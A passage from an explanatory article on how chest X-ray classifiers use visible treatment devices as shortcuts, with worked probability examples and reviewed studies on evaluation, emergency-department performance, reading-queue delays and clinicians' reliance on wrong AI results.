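\end{aligned}
$$

The classifier has to detect the current disease, which a drain predicts mainly because an earlier disease led to both. A doctor who knows the earlier diagnosis already knows most of what the drain can reveal about that disease, so a score based on the drain repeats the doctor's conclusion. A radiologist may know less than the treating doctor, and Agarwal and colleagues note that some requests contain no clinical information. Even then, the radiologist can see the drain.

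The third path runs from treatment back to disease, and it can weaken or even reverse the link between the device and the disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients arrive with an effusion, and doctors drain 80 of them and nobody else. On radiographs taken just after the drains go in, all 80 patients with a drain still have an effusion, compared with 20 of the other 920, or 2%. The drains look much the same on later radiographs, even as they clear the effusions. After a few days, they have cleared 60 of the 80, so only 25% of the patients with a drain still have an effusion. Once they have cleared 79, the figure is about 1%, which is lower than the 2% among patients without a drain.

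A pacemaker usually stays in place for life. It shows that the patient once had a heart rhythm problem, but it is weak evidence about whether there is fluid in the lungs today. A central line, however, can be evidence of a new pneumothorax that nobody has diagnosed yet, because inserting it can puncture the lung.

Patients also receive devices for other illnesses, and hospitals differ in whom they treat and how. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of clinical protocols that make patients with pacemakers unusually likely to have heart failure in a particular dataset. Suppose that 60% of effusion patients at each of two hospitals have a device. At the first hospital, 6% of the other patients also have one, so a device raises a 10% probability of effusion to 53%. The second hospital has a large intensive care unit, and 40% of its patients without an effusion have a device, so a device raises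 the same 10% probability only to 14%. A classifier that learned how strongly a device indicates effusion at the first hospital would overestimate the risk for every patient with a device at the second.

The labels add another path, because knowing the patient's history can make a radiologist more likely to report a finding such as edema. In a study by Cohen and Ellett (2012), included in Castillo and colleagues' review, radiologists described the position of a child's nasogastric tube in 95% of reports when the request asked about it, but in only 4 of 13 when it did not.

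### Counting the same device twice

Even accurate evidence can mislead a reader who counts it twice. Suppose a patient's probability of disease before the radiograph (the pre-test probability) is 10%. The radiologist then sees a device whose presence multiplies the odds of disease by 10. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%.

The radiologist then looks at a classifier's score. If the score only repeats the device, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 53%. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 10 again:

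$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 10\times 10 = 11.1,$$

which is a probability of 92%. The right multiplier for a score $S$, once the reader has taken the device $V$ into account, is

$$\frac{P(S\mid \text{disease},\,V)}{P(S\mid \text{no disease},\,V)}$$

This ratio is 1 if the score depends only on the device.

A real classifier usually gets some of its information from the lungs. If the evidence from the lungs alone would multiply the odds by 3, the radiologist should raise the probability from 53% to 77%. If the score combines that evidence with the device and the radiologist treats the whole score as new information, the odds rise by a factor of 30 and the probability reaches 97%.

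Even a high score can be a reason to think an effusion less likely. In the effusion subset, 88% of the patients with a device had an effusion. If a well-calibrated classifier gives one of them a score of 80%, something else in the image has made an effusion slightly less likely. A radiologist who started from 88% should lower the estimate, but could easily take the 80% as confirmation.

There is evidence that radiologists make this kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the model's predictions and fitted an equation for how the radiologist combined the two sources. In simplified form,

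$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{AI likelihood ratio}) + d\,\log(\text{radiologist's own odds})$$

A reader who combines the evidence correctly has $b=d=1$ and uses an AI likelihood ratio that accounts for any overlap with the reader's own information. In the version that best matched the data, $b$ was smaller than $d$, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and the likelihood ratio ignored the overlap.

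The two errors partly cancel. In the device example, a radiologist with $b=0.5$ and $d=1$ who ignored the overlap would reach 78%, below 92% but still well above 53%. The same low weight would also make the radiologist undervalue new evidence from the lungs. In the experiment, the predictions helped when the model was very confident and made diagnosis worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the model alone.

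The experiment provides direct evidence that experts treat overlapping information as independent, but it did not measure whether the overlap came from devices. All the patients were seen at a first encounter and had no earlier radiographs, so they probably had fewer treatment devices than intensive care patients.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) simulated a clinician who combined an image model's prediction from a hip radiograph with patient data as if the two were independent. The simulated clinician's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on the image and the patient data together. With data on hospital processes added, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, but AUROC measures only how well the scores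 rank patients. If double counting moved every patient with a device from 53% to 92%, the ranking might barely change while the probabilities became badly wrong.

### How much a classifier adds to the patient's history

If the reader already has the patient's history, a classifier is useful for what it adds to that history. Wang, Zhang and Oberst measured this in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They linked MIMIC-CXR images to discharge notes from each patient's earlier hospital admissions, leaving out all notes from the current admission. They trained on 167,291 images and tested on 20,770, with no patient in both sets.

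They first trained text classifiers to predict the new radiograph's labels from the old notes alone, with an AUROC of 0.75 for edema. In a simpler version, the most informative words for edema included "Lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid. Those for pneumothorax included "tube" and "pigtail", a type of drain. They used the text classifier's output as the patient's pre-test probability.

Next, they tested an image classifier in two ways that stopped the history from predicting the label. In the matched test, they paired each positive image with a negative image from a patient with nearly the same pre-test probability. In the reweighted test, they kept all the images but gave more weight to surprising ones, such as an effusion in a patient with a low pre-test probability. The weights use the formula Makar and colleagues used in training, with pre-test probability in place of the device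 label.

The table gives the AUROC for the notes alone and for the image classifier on each test.

| Label | Notes alone | Images, ordinary test | Images, reweighted | Images, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Atelectasis | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
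| Pneumonia | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Support devices | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Matching significantly lowered the AUROC for all 13 labels in the study, and reweighting did so for six. The classifier still did much better than chance on matched effusion patients, so its score did not come only from reconstructing their history. By contrast, the AUROC of Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture model fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when they matched patients on personal and hospital variables. Another hip fracture model stayed at 0.99 after matching, although fewer variables were available for that test.

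Wang and colleagues also divided patients into quarters by pre-test probability. The AUROC for edema was 0.90 in the lowest quarter and 0.81 in the highest. But with a single threshold for all patients, the classifier found only 25% of edema cases in the lowest quarter and 52% in the highest, with specificities of 99% and 87%. Scores were higher for high-risk patients whether or not they had edema. When each quarter had its own threshold, set to give 95% specificity, sensitivity was 60% in the lowest quarter and 30% in the highest.

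### Shortcuts or harder cases?

The drop after matching has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may use visible signs of the patient's history, including devices, and those signs stop helping once patients are matched on history. Or the matched negatives may be harder to classify. For example, a patient with long-standing heart failure but no edema today may have an enlarged heart and old lung changes that look like edema. Wang and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data, and they did not link the drop to devices or any other image feature.

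The difference between the two tests suggests that harder cases account for part of the drop in AUROC after matching. The earlier hypothetical classifier, which adds a fixed amount to its score for a device, has an AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary data. Matching patients on device status would reduce it to 0.74, and reweighting would reduce it to 0.71 if there were equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A simple shortcut should therefore cause similar drops in both tests. For edema, however, matching lowered the real classifier's AUROC by 0.14, while reweighting lowered it by only 0.03. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the matched negatives are unusually difficult. Alternatively, errors in the estimated pre-test probabilities may have made the weights too weak.

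The support-device row supports the same conclusion. A pacemaker is plainly visible on the radiograph, so a classifier has little need to infer it from the patient's history. But the classifier's AUROC for support devices fell by 0.07 after matching, the same as for effusion. One likely cause is label error. Wang and colleagues counted every image without an explicit positive label as negative, and reports often leave out devices that have been in place for a long time. Matching selects negatives whose notes resemble those of patients with devices, and some of those patients probably have a device that the report did not mention.

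Unreported devices could also explain why, at 95% specificity within each group, the classifier found 56% of devices in patients whose earlier notes mentioned device-related terms but 79% in patients whose notes did not. Images labeled negative despite showing a device would raise the threshold in the first group. Labels could also miss a chronic effusion that a report describes only as "unchanged", so label errors may account for part of the drop for effusion too.

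The study covers one hospital and only patients with an earlier admission. To find out how much devices contribute, a tester could repeat the matching with device labels as well as notes, or remove the devices from the matched images and see whether the scores change.

### A test by purpose

For a particular use, a developer can ask what a doctor would do differently if the score rose only because of the device. If the doctor should not make that change, the device is not legitimate evidence for that use.

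In first detection, the doctor is looking for undiagnosed disease. A drain for a pneumothorax should not raise the pneumothorax score, because that would direct attention to a patient who has already been diagnosed and treated. Developers should measure sensitivity in patients without a device that treats the finding, and check that adding such a device to an image does not change the score.

A device that treats a condition other than the one being classified is a harder case. Patients with pacemakers may be more likely than average to have undiagnosed edema, so a pacemaker can be useful evidence of it. If a radiologist reads the classifier's edema score alongside the image, the score should exclude the pacemaker or show its contribution separately, so that the radiologist doesn't count it twice. If the software only decides which image a radiologist reads first, no one has considered the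 pacemaker yet, and using it could improve the order. This works only while pacemakers predict edema about as well at that hospital as they did in the training data.

In follow-up of treated disease, nearly every patient has the device, so its presence is almost useless for identifying who has improved. If the drain itself keeps the score high, a doctor might leave it in too long. The relevant test is whether the score falls when the air or fluid has gone, using only patients with the device. Overall AUROC on a mix of treated and healthy patients would not measure this. The drain's position still matters to the doctor, but the software can report it separately.

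The case for using devices is strongest when the aim is to predict severity, such as who will die or need intensive care. A breathing tube or a Swan-Ganz catheter reflects a clinical judgement that the patient is very ill, and a doctor may be right to respond by monitoring the patient more closely. Other records of care can also be informative. Badgeley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which, for 68% of the laboratory tests that predicted death, the timing of the order was a better predictor than the result.

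The doctor at the bedside already knows about the breathing tube, however, so the developer should compare the classifier with a simple model that has the device list and vital signs. The outcome must also be something the device does not already reveal, since predicting ventilation from an image that shows a breathing tube is useless. If the task is instead to grade current edema, a breathing tube should not change the grade, because a doctor might use it to adjust the drug dose.

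A doctor should not use a prediction that relies on the presence of a device to decide whether a patient needs that device. If drains work well, patients with a drained pneumothorax may have a lower risk of death than patients with an undrained pneumothorax of the same size. A classifier trained on these outcomes could learn to associate drains with low risk. Its predictions would be accurate for patients who keep their drains, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to remove a drain because the predicted risk was low.

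## What does reliance on devices mean for untreated patients?

A patient with a new effusion usually arrives at the hospital without a drain, a central line or a breathing tube. If a classifier relies on devices, its effusion score for this patient will be too low. The software may then fail to flag the radiograph, place it late in the reading queue, or give the doctor a negative result that makes the fluid easier to overlook. The score rises once doctors have found the effusion and inserted a drain, which is too late to help with the diagnosis.

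None of the studies discussed here followed patients to see whether a classifier's reliance on devices led to a late diagnosis, a complication or a death. They cover separate steps toward such harm, such as how well software detects disease in an emergency department and how doctors respond to a wrong result. For edema, even the effect of a device on the classifier's score is inferred, because nobody appears to have measured it.

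### The same classifier on a ward and in an emergency department

The hypothetical classifier used earlier to explain stratified evaluation detects 84% of patients with the finding who have a device and 31% of those who don't. Suppose 90 of every 100 ward patients with the finding have a device, compared with 10 of every 100 emergency department patients with the finding.

| | Detected, with a device | Detected, without a device | Total detected |
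|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 76 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 79 of 100 |
| Emergency department | 8 of 10 | 28 of 90 | 36 of 100 |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in both rows. Sensitivity depends on which sick patients are in the sample, and in an outpatient clinic where nobody had a device, this classifier would find 31 of every 100 patients with the disease. Developers often expect sensitivity to carry over from one hospital to another because, unlike the share of positive results that are correct, it does not depend on how common the disease is.

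The threshold of 1.5 suits the ward, where a lower one would flag most of the healthy patients with a device. In the emergency department, few healthy patients have devices, so the high threshold prevents fewer false alarms but still misses most of the sick patients. If 2% of the healthy emergency patients had a device, the false alarm rate would be 8%, compared with 11% on the ward, so a hospital that checked only specificity would conclude that the software worked better in the emergency department.

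Lowering the threshold to about 0.3 would bring sensitivity in the emergency department back to 79%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 40%. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 90 of whom have the finding, the classifier would detect 71 cases instead of 33 and raise about 365 false alarms instead of 69. A local threshold corrects for the missing device points, but the classifier still separates sick from healthy patients less well in the emergency department (AUROC 0.77) than on the ward (AUROC 0.92).

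### Delay in the reading queue

Some software sorts the radiographs waiting for a radiologist. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, proposed this because long worklists can delay treatment. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured the delay at a Munich hospital without such software. Radiologists there reported supine radiographs with a pneumothorax after an average of 1 hour 30 minutes, and those without one after 1 hour 40 minutes. Rueckel and colleagues estimate that an experienced radiologist needs only one or two minutes to read a radiograph, so the radiographs spent most of that time waiting to be read.

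Suppose 50 radiographs are waiting. One belongs to an untreated patient with the finding, 10 to treated patients who still have it, 10 to patients with a device but no finding, and 29 to patients with neither. If they were read in random order, an average of 24.5 would be read before the untreated patient's. Sorting by the hypothetical classifier's score would reduce this to about 14 if the classifier added no points for devices. Because it adds 1.5 points for a device, sorting would reduce it only to about 22, so reliance on devices removes most of the benefit of sorting. The eight extra readings would take roughly 8 to 15 minutes, a delay that can matter for a growing pneumothorax but seldom does for a small effusion.

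The result can also be worse than random order. If the list came mostly from intensive care, with 20 treated patients who still had the finding, 20 who had a device but not the finding, and 9 with neither, about 32 radiographs would be ahead of the untreated patient's. These figures are calculated; the studies discussed here did not measure where untreated patients end up in a real queue.

### Tests in emergency departments and intensive care

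*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* includes a rare test on patients without devices. CheXNet, the research network trained on NIH images, scored 563 upright radiographs from a Munich emergency department, all free of tubes and other foreign material. Three radiology residents and three residents from other specialties read the same images, and three board-certified radiologists provided the reference standard. The table gives AUROCs measured against the most sensitive version of that standard.

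| Finding | CheXNet, original test | CheXNet, emergency | Other residents | Radiology residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.889 | 0.719 | 0.837 | 0.964 |
| Effusion | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.965 |
| Pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.865 | 0.939 |

CheXNet did much worse on pneumothorax than in its original test, where most pneumothoraces had a drain. Its AUROC for effusion and pneumonia did not fall, which is the best evidence so far that a classifier trained on ordinary hospital data can recognise these findings without a device. Part of the improvement on these findings could come from the newer test's upright images and more reliable labels.

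The effusion result does not show how many patients CheXNet would have missed, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A threshold chosen on inpatients could still be too high for emergency patients. The test did not include edema.

Care settings also differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut. The same benchmark includes 166 patients, most of them critically ill, who had a supine radiograph and a CT scan within 90 minutes of each other. CheXNet's AUROC for effusion was 0.76 in this group, lower than in the emergency department, although critically ill patients usually have more devices. The radiologists' AUROC was 0.71, so they also found these effusions hard to detect.

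Studies of commercial software usually report sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold. López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues tested one product on 784 emergency patients in Madrid (*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, 2024). Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues tested another on 499 consecutive patients at four German hospitals (*Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, 2023).

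| Study | Patients | Sensitivity, effusion | Sensitivity, pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| López Alcolea and colleagues | Emergency | 60% (46–72) | 100% (16–100) |
| Niehoff and colleagues | All departments | 74% (65–82) | 70% (40–89) |
| Basar and colleagues | Patients who also had CT | 84% (79–89) | 90% (71–97) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Emergency and intensive care, supine | – | 67% (58–75) |

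The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated from the published figures for the second and fourth rows. Only Nakamura and colleagues compared patients with and without a chest tube, and they found little difference. Their sample probably included a disproportionate number of severe cases, because every patient also had a CT scan.

Effusion sensitivity was lowest in the emergency department, as we would expect if the classifiers relied on devices. But the studies used different products and reference standards, and the Madrid effusions seem to have been difficult, since a radiology resident found only 67% of them. López Alcolea and colleagues report that the software detected moderate and large effusions but often misclassified subtle ones as harmless blurring of the costophrenic angle. About 20% of their patients had surgical material such as staples, heart valves or stents, but they do not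 report sensitivity separately for these patients.

The 100% for pneumothorax is almost uninformative. The sample contained three pneumothoraces, but the published interval matches a result of two out of two. The third was apparently labelled "doubtful", a category the researchers left out of the calculation.

### Small disease or a missing device?

A classifier can also miss an untreated patient because the disease is early. Rueckel and colleagues could separate this cause from the absence of a chest tube in their Munich pneumothorax data. They measured the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall in 677 one-sided pneumothoraces, all on supine radiographs. They tested successive versions of a prototype from Siemens Healthineers, where several of the researchers worked.

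| | Without a chest tube | With a chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces | 170 | 507 |
| Gap under 1 cm | 41% | 40% |
| Gap of 1–2 cm | 27% | 32% |
| Gap over 2 cm | 32% | 28% |
| AUROC, Algorithm 1 | 0.60 (0.56–0.65) | 0.77 (0.74–0.79) |
| AUROC, Algorithm 2 | 0.83 (0.80–0.87) | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |

The sizes are nearly the same in both columns and every patient was lying down, so neither size nor view can explain why Algorithm 1 did so much worse on patients without a tube. For pneumothorax, this is stronger evidence than most comparisons between treated and untreated patients, although it comes from one hospital.

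Pneumothorax size also affects performance. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, an earlier study by Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues at the same hospital, found that CheXNet's AUROC was 0.72 for pleural gaps under 1 cm and 0.82 for gaps over 2 cm. A second network's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74. In the multi-cohort benchmark, however, tubes in the comparison group cancelled the advantage of a large pneumothorax. When large pneumothoraces without a tube were compared against patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, CheXNet's AUROC was 0.55, with an interval that included chance (0.495 to 0.605).

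Algorithm 2 had a smaller gap, and for pneumothoraces over 1 cm the difference between patients with and without a tube was no longer significant. Rueckel and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which every pneumothorax was outlined, compared with about half for Algorithm 1. But Algorithm 2 also learned from images from several more hospitals, including a small number from the test hospital, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Some bias remained for the smallest pneumothoraces, perhaps because many were too small to outline and so were missing from the training data.

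No comparable study exists for effusion or edema. The Madrid result suggests that the software missed many effusions because they were small, but it cannot show how many more it would have found in the same patients with a drain in place.

### How doctors respond to a wrong result

Most hospitals use this software alongside a doctor, who could notice an effusion that the classifier missed. Experiments suggest that doctors do this less reliably after seeing a wrong result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's results with or without a heatmap. The participants diagnosed the cause of respiratory failure from case descriptions and radiographs. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased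 AI, despite explanations*, they were right about 73% of the time without help. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heatmap.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help the clinicians recover that accuracy.

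None of the biased models described in that account relied on devices. A heatmap would probably help even less with an untreated patient than it did in the experiment. It may highlight a drain that causes a false alarm, but if the model misses a condition because there is no drain, the image contains nothing to highlight.

A 2026 study tested how well people read mammograms when software misses a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 cases, in which the software wrongly cleared 14 and wrongly flagged 14. Median sensitivity was 71% for unassisted readers but 39% when the software had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed readers also looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time.

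If doctors reacted the same way to the hypothetical classifier, they would find about 27 of the 69 untreated patients it missed. Even if they also found all 31 patients it flagged, they would find 58 of the 100, compared with 71 without the software. The drop could be smaller for chest radiographs, because a large effusion is easier to see than most early breast cancers. Doctors also know why the patient came to hospital, and may look again if the patient is breathless.

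### False alarms after treatment has worked

The opposite error affects patients whose air or fluid has gone but whose drain is still in place. The hypothetical classifier flags 50% of patients who have a device but no disease, compared with 7% of those who have neither. In the RadEdit experiment described earlier, one classifier still flagged a pneumothorax in 82% of images after the air was edited out of them and the drain left in.

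A doctor who believes the alarm might leave the drain in longer, repeat the radiograph or order a CT scan. In the simulation study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors looked at 20 radiographs and said whether they would order a CT scan, before and after seeing the software's marks. Its subtitle describes the effect as "redirecting rather than reducing chest CT use". The cases included radiographs without a pneumothorax, but nothing indicates that those radiographs showed drains.

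False alarms are common enough to affect how doctors work. In Niehoff and colleagues' study, the software correctly identified 7 of 10 pneumothoraces and wrongly reported 23 others. The radiologists also identified 7 in their written reports, with about 2 false alarms. The study does not give the causes of the software's false alarms, but *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes, skin folds and rib edges among the common sources in earlier research.

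A drain stays in place from one day to the next, so the same false alarm can return on every follow-up radiograph. Radiologists may learn to dismiss the alerts, including a correct one when the lung collapses again. This risk is plausible, but the experiments above did not test whether readers stop paying attention to alerts. They tested readers who followed wrong advice.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. Rueckel and colleagues warn that a patient with a chest tube may still have a little air that nobody can see on the radiograph. Only a CT scan or another more sensitive test would show whether the classifier or the radiologist was right.

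### What a hospital can check before use

The most useful figure is sensitivity in patients who have the finding but no device that treats it, at the threshold the hospital plans to use. The last radiograph taken before a drain was inserted is a good source of such images. These patients had been diagnosed, though, so the sample leaves out people whose disease everybody missed. Same-day CT scans can reveal some of those missed cases. The choice of reference also matters for other findings. *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* compared a model with a diagnosis based on several sources of evidence, and found lower accuracy than earlier studies that had used radiologists' opinions as the reference.

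The hospital also needs enough cases. For each number of cases, the table shows the 95% interval if the software detects 80% of them, and how many consecutive emergency radiographs the hospital would need to find that many. The radiograph counts use the share of Madrid patients with each finding (9.1% for effusion and 0.38% for pneumothorax) and assume that 90% of those patients have no device.

| Cases without a device | Interval around 80% | Radiographs needed, effusion | Radiographs needed, pneumothorax |
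|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 240 | 5,800 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 610 | 14,500 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 1,200 | 29,000 |
| 250 | 75–84% | 3,100 | 73,000 |

The pneumothorax column is very rough because it depends on three patients, but it still shows that a hospital would have to search its records for pneumothoraces instead of waiting for new cases. Searching does not distort sensitivity as long as it finds mild and severe cases equally well. The hospital would need about 125 cases with devices and 125 without to estimate the difference in sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, assuming a sensitivity of about 80%. It should also record the size of each pneumothorax so that the two groups can be matched on it.

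Specificity should be tested in patients who have a device but not the finding, including those whose drain is still in place after a CT scan has shown that the air or fluid is gone. Intensive care units have many patients with devices, so finding enough of them is less of a problem for this group. Results for drains and pacemakers should be reported separately. The detector that Tang and colleagues tested could identify patients with breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines, but the study did not cover drains or pacemakers, so a person would have to check the images for those.

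Finally, the hospital can set its own threshold, if the product allows it. It should choose the threshold using patients from the department where the software will run, then check the result on a second group of patients. A small change in the threshold can greatly affect how many findings the software detects. In Niehoff and colleagues' study, the software rated its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10 and displayed those rated 6 or higher. At that setting it detected 74% of effusions. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced this to 49%, and raising it to 8 reduced it to 23%, while specificity rose only from 97% to 99% and then to almost 100%.

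The manufacturer had preset the software to hide ratings of 5 or lower, so a hospital using that setting could raise the threshold but not lower it to make the software more sensitive. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could not adjust the threshold. If a product with a fixed threshold misses too many untreated patients, the hospital can ask the manufacturer for a different setting or not use the product in the emergency department.
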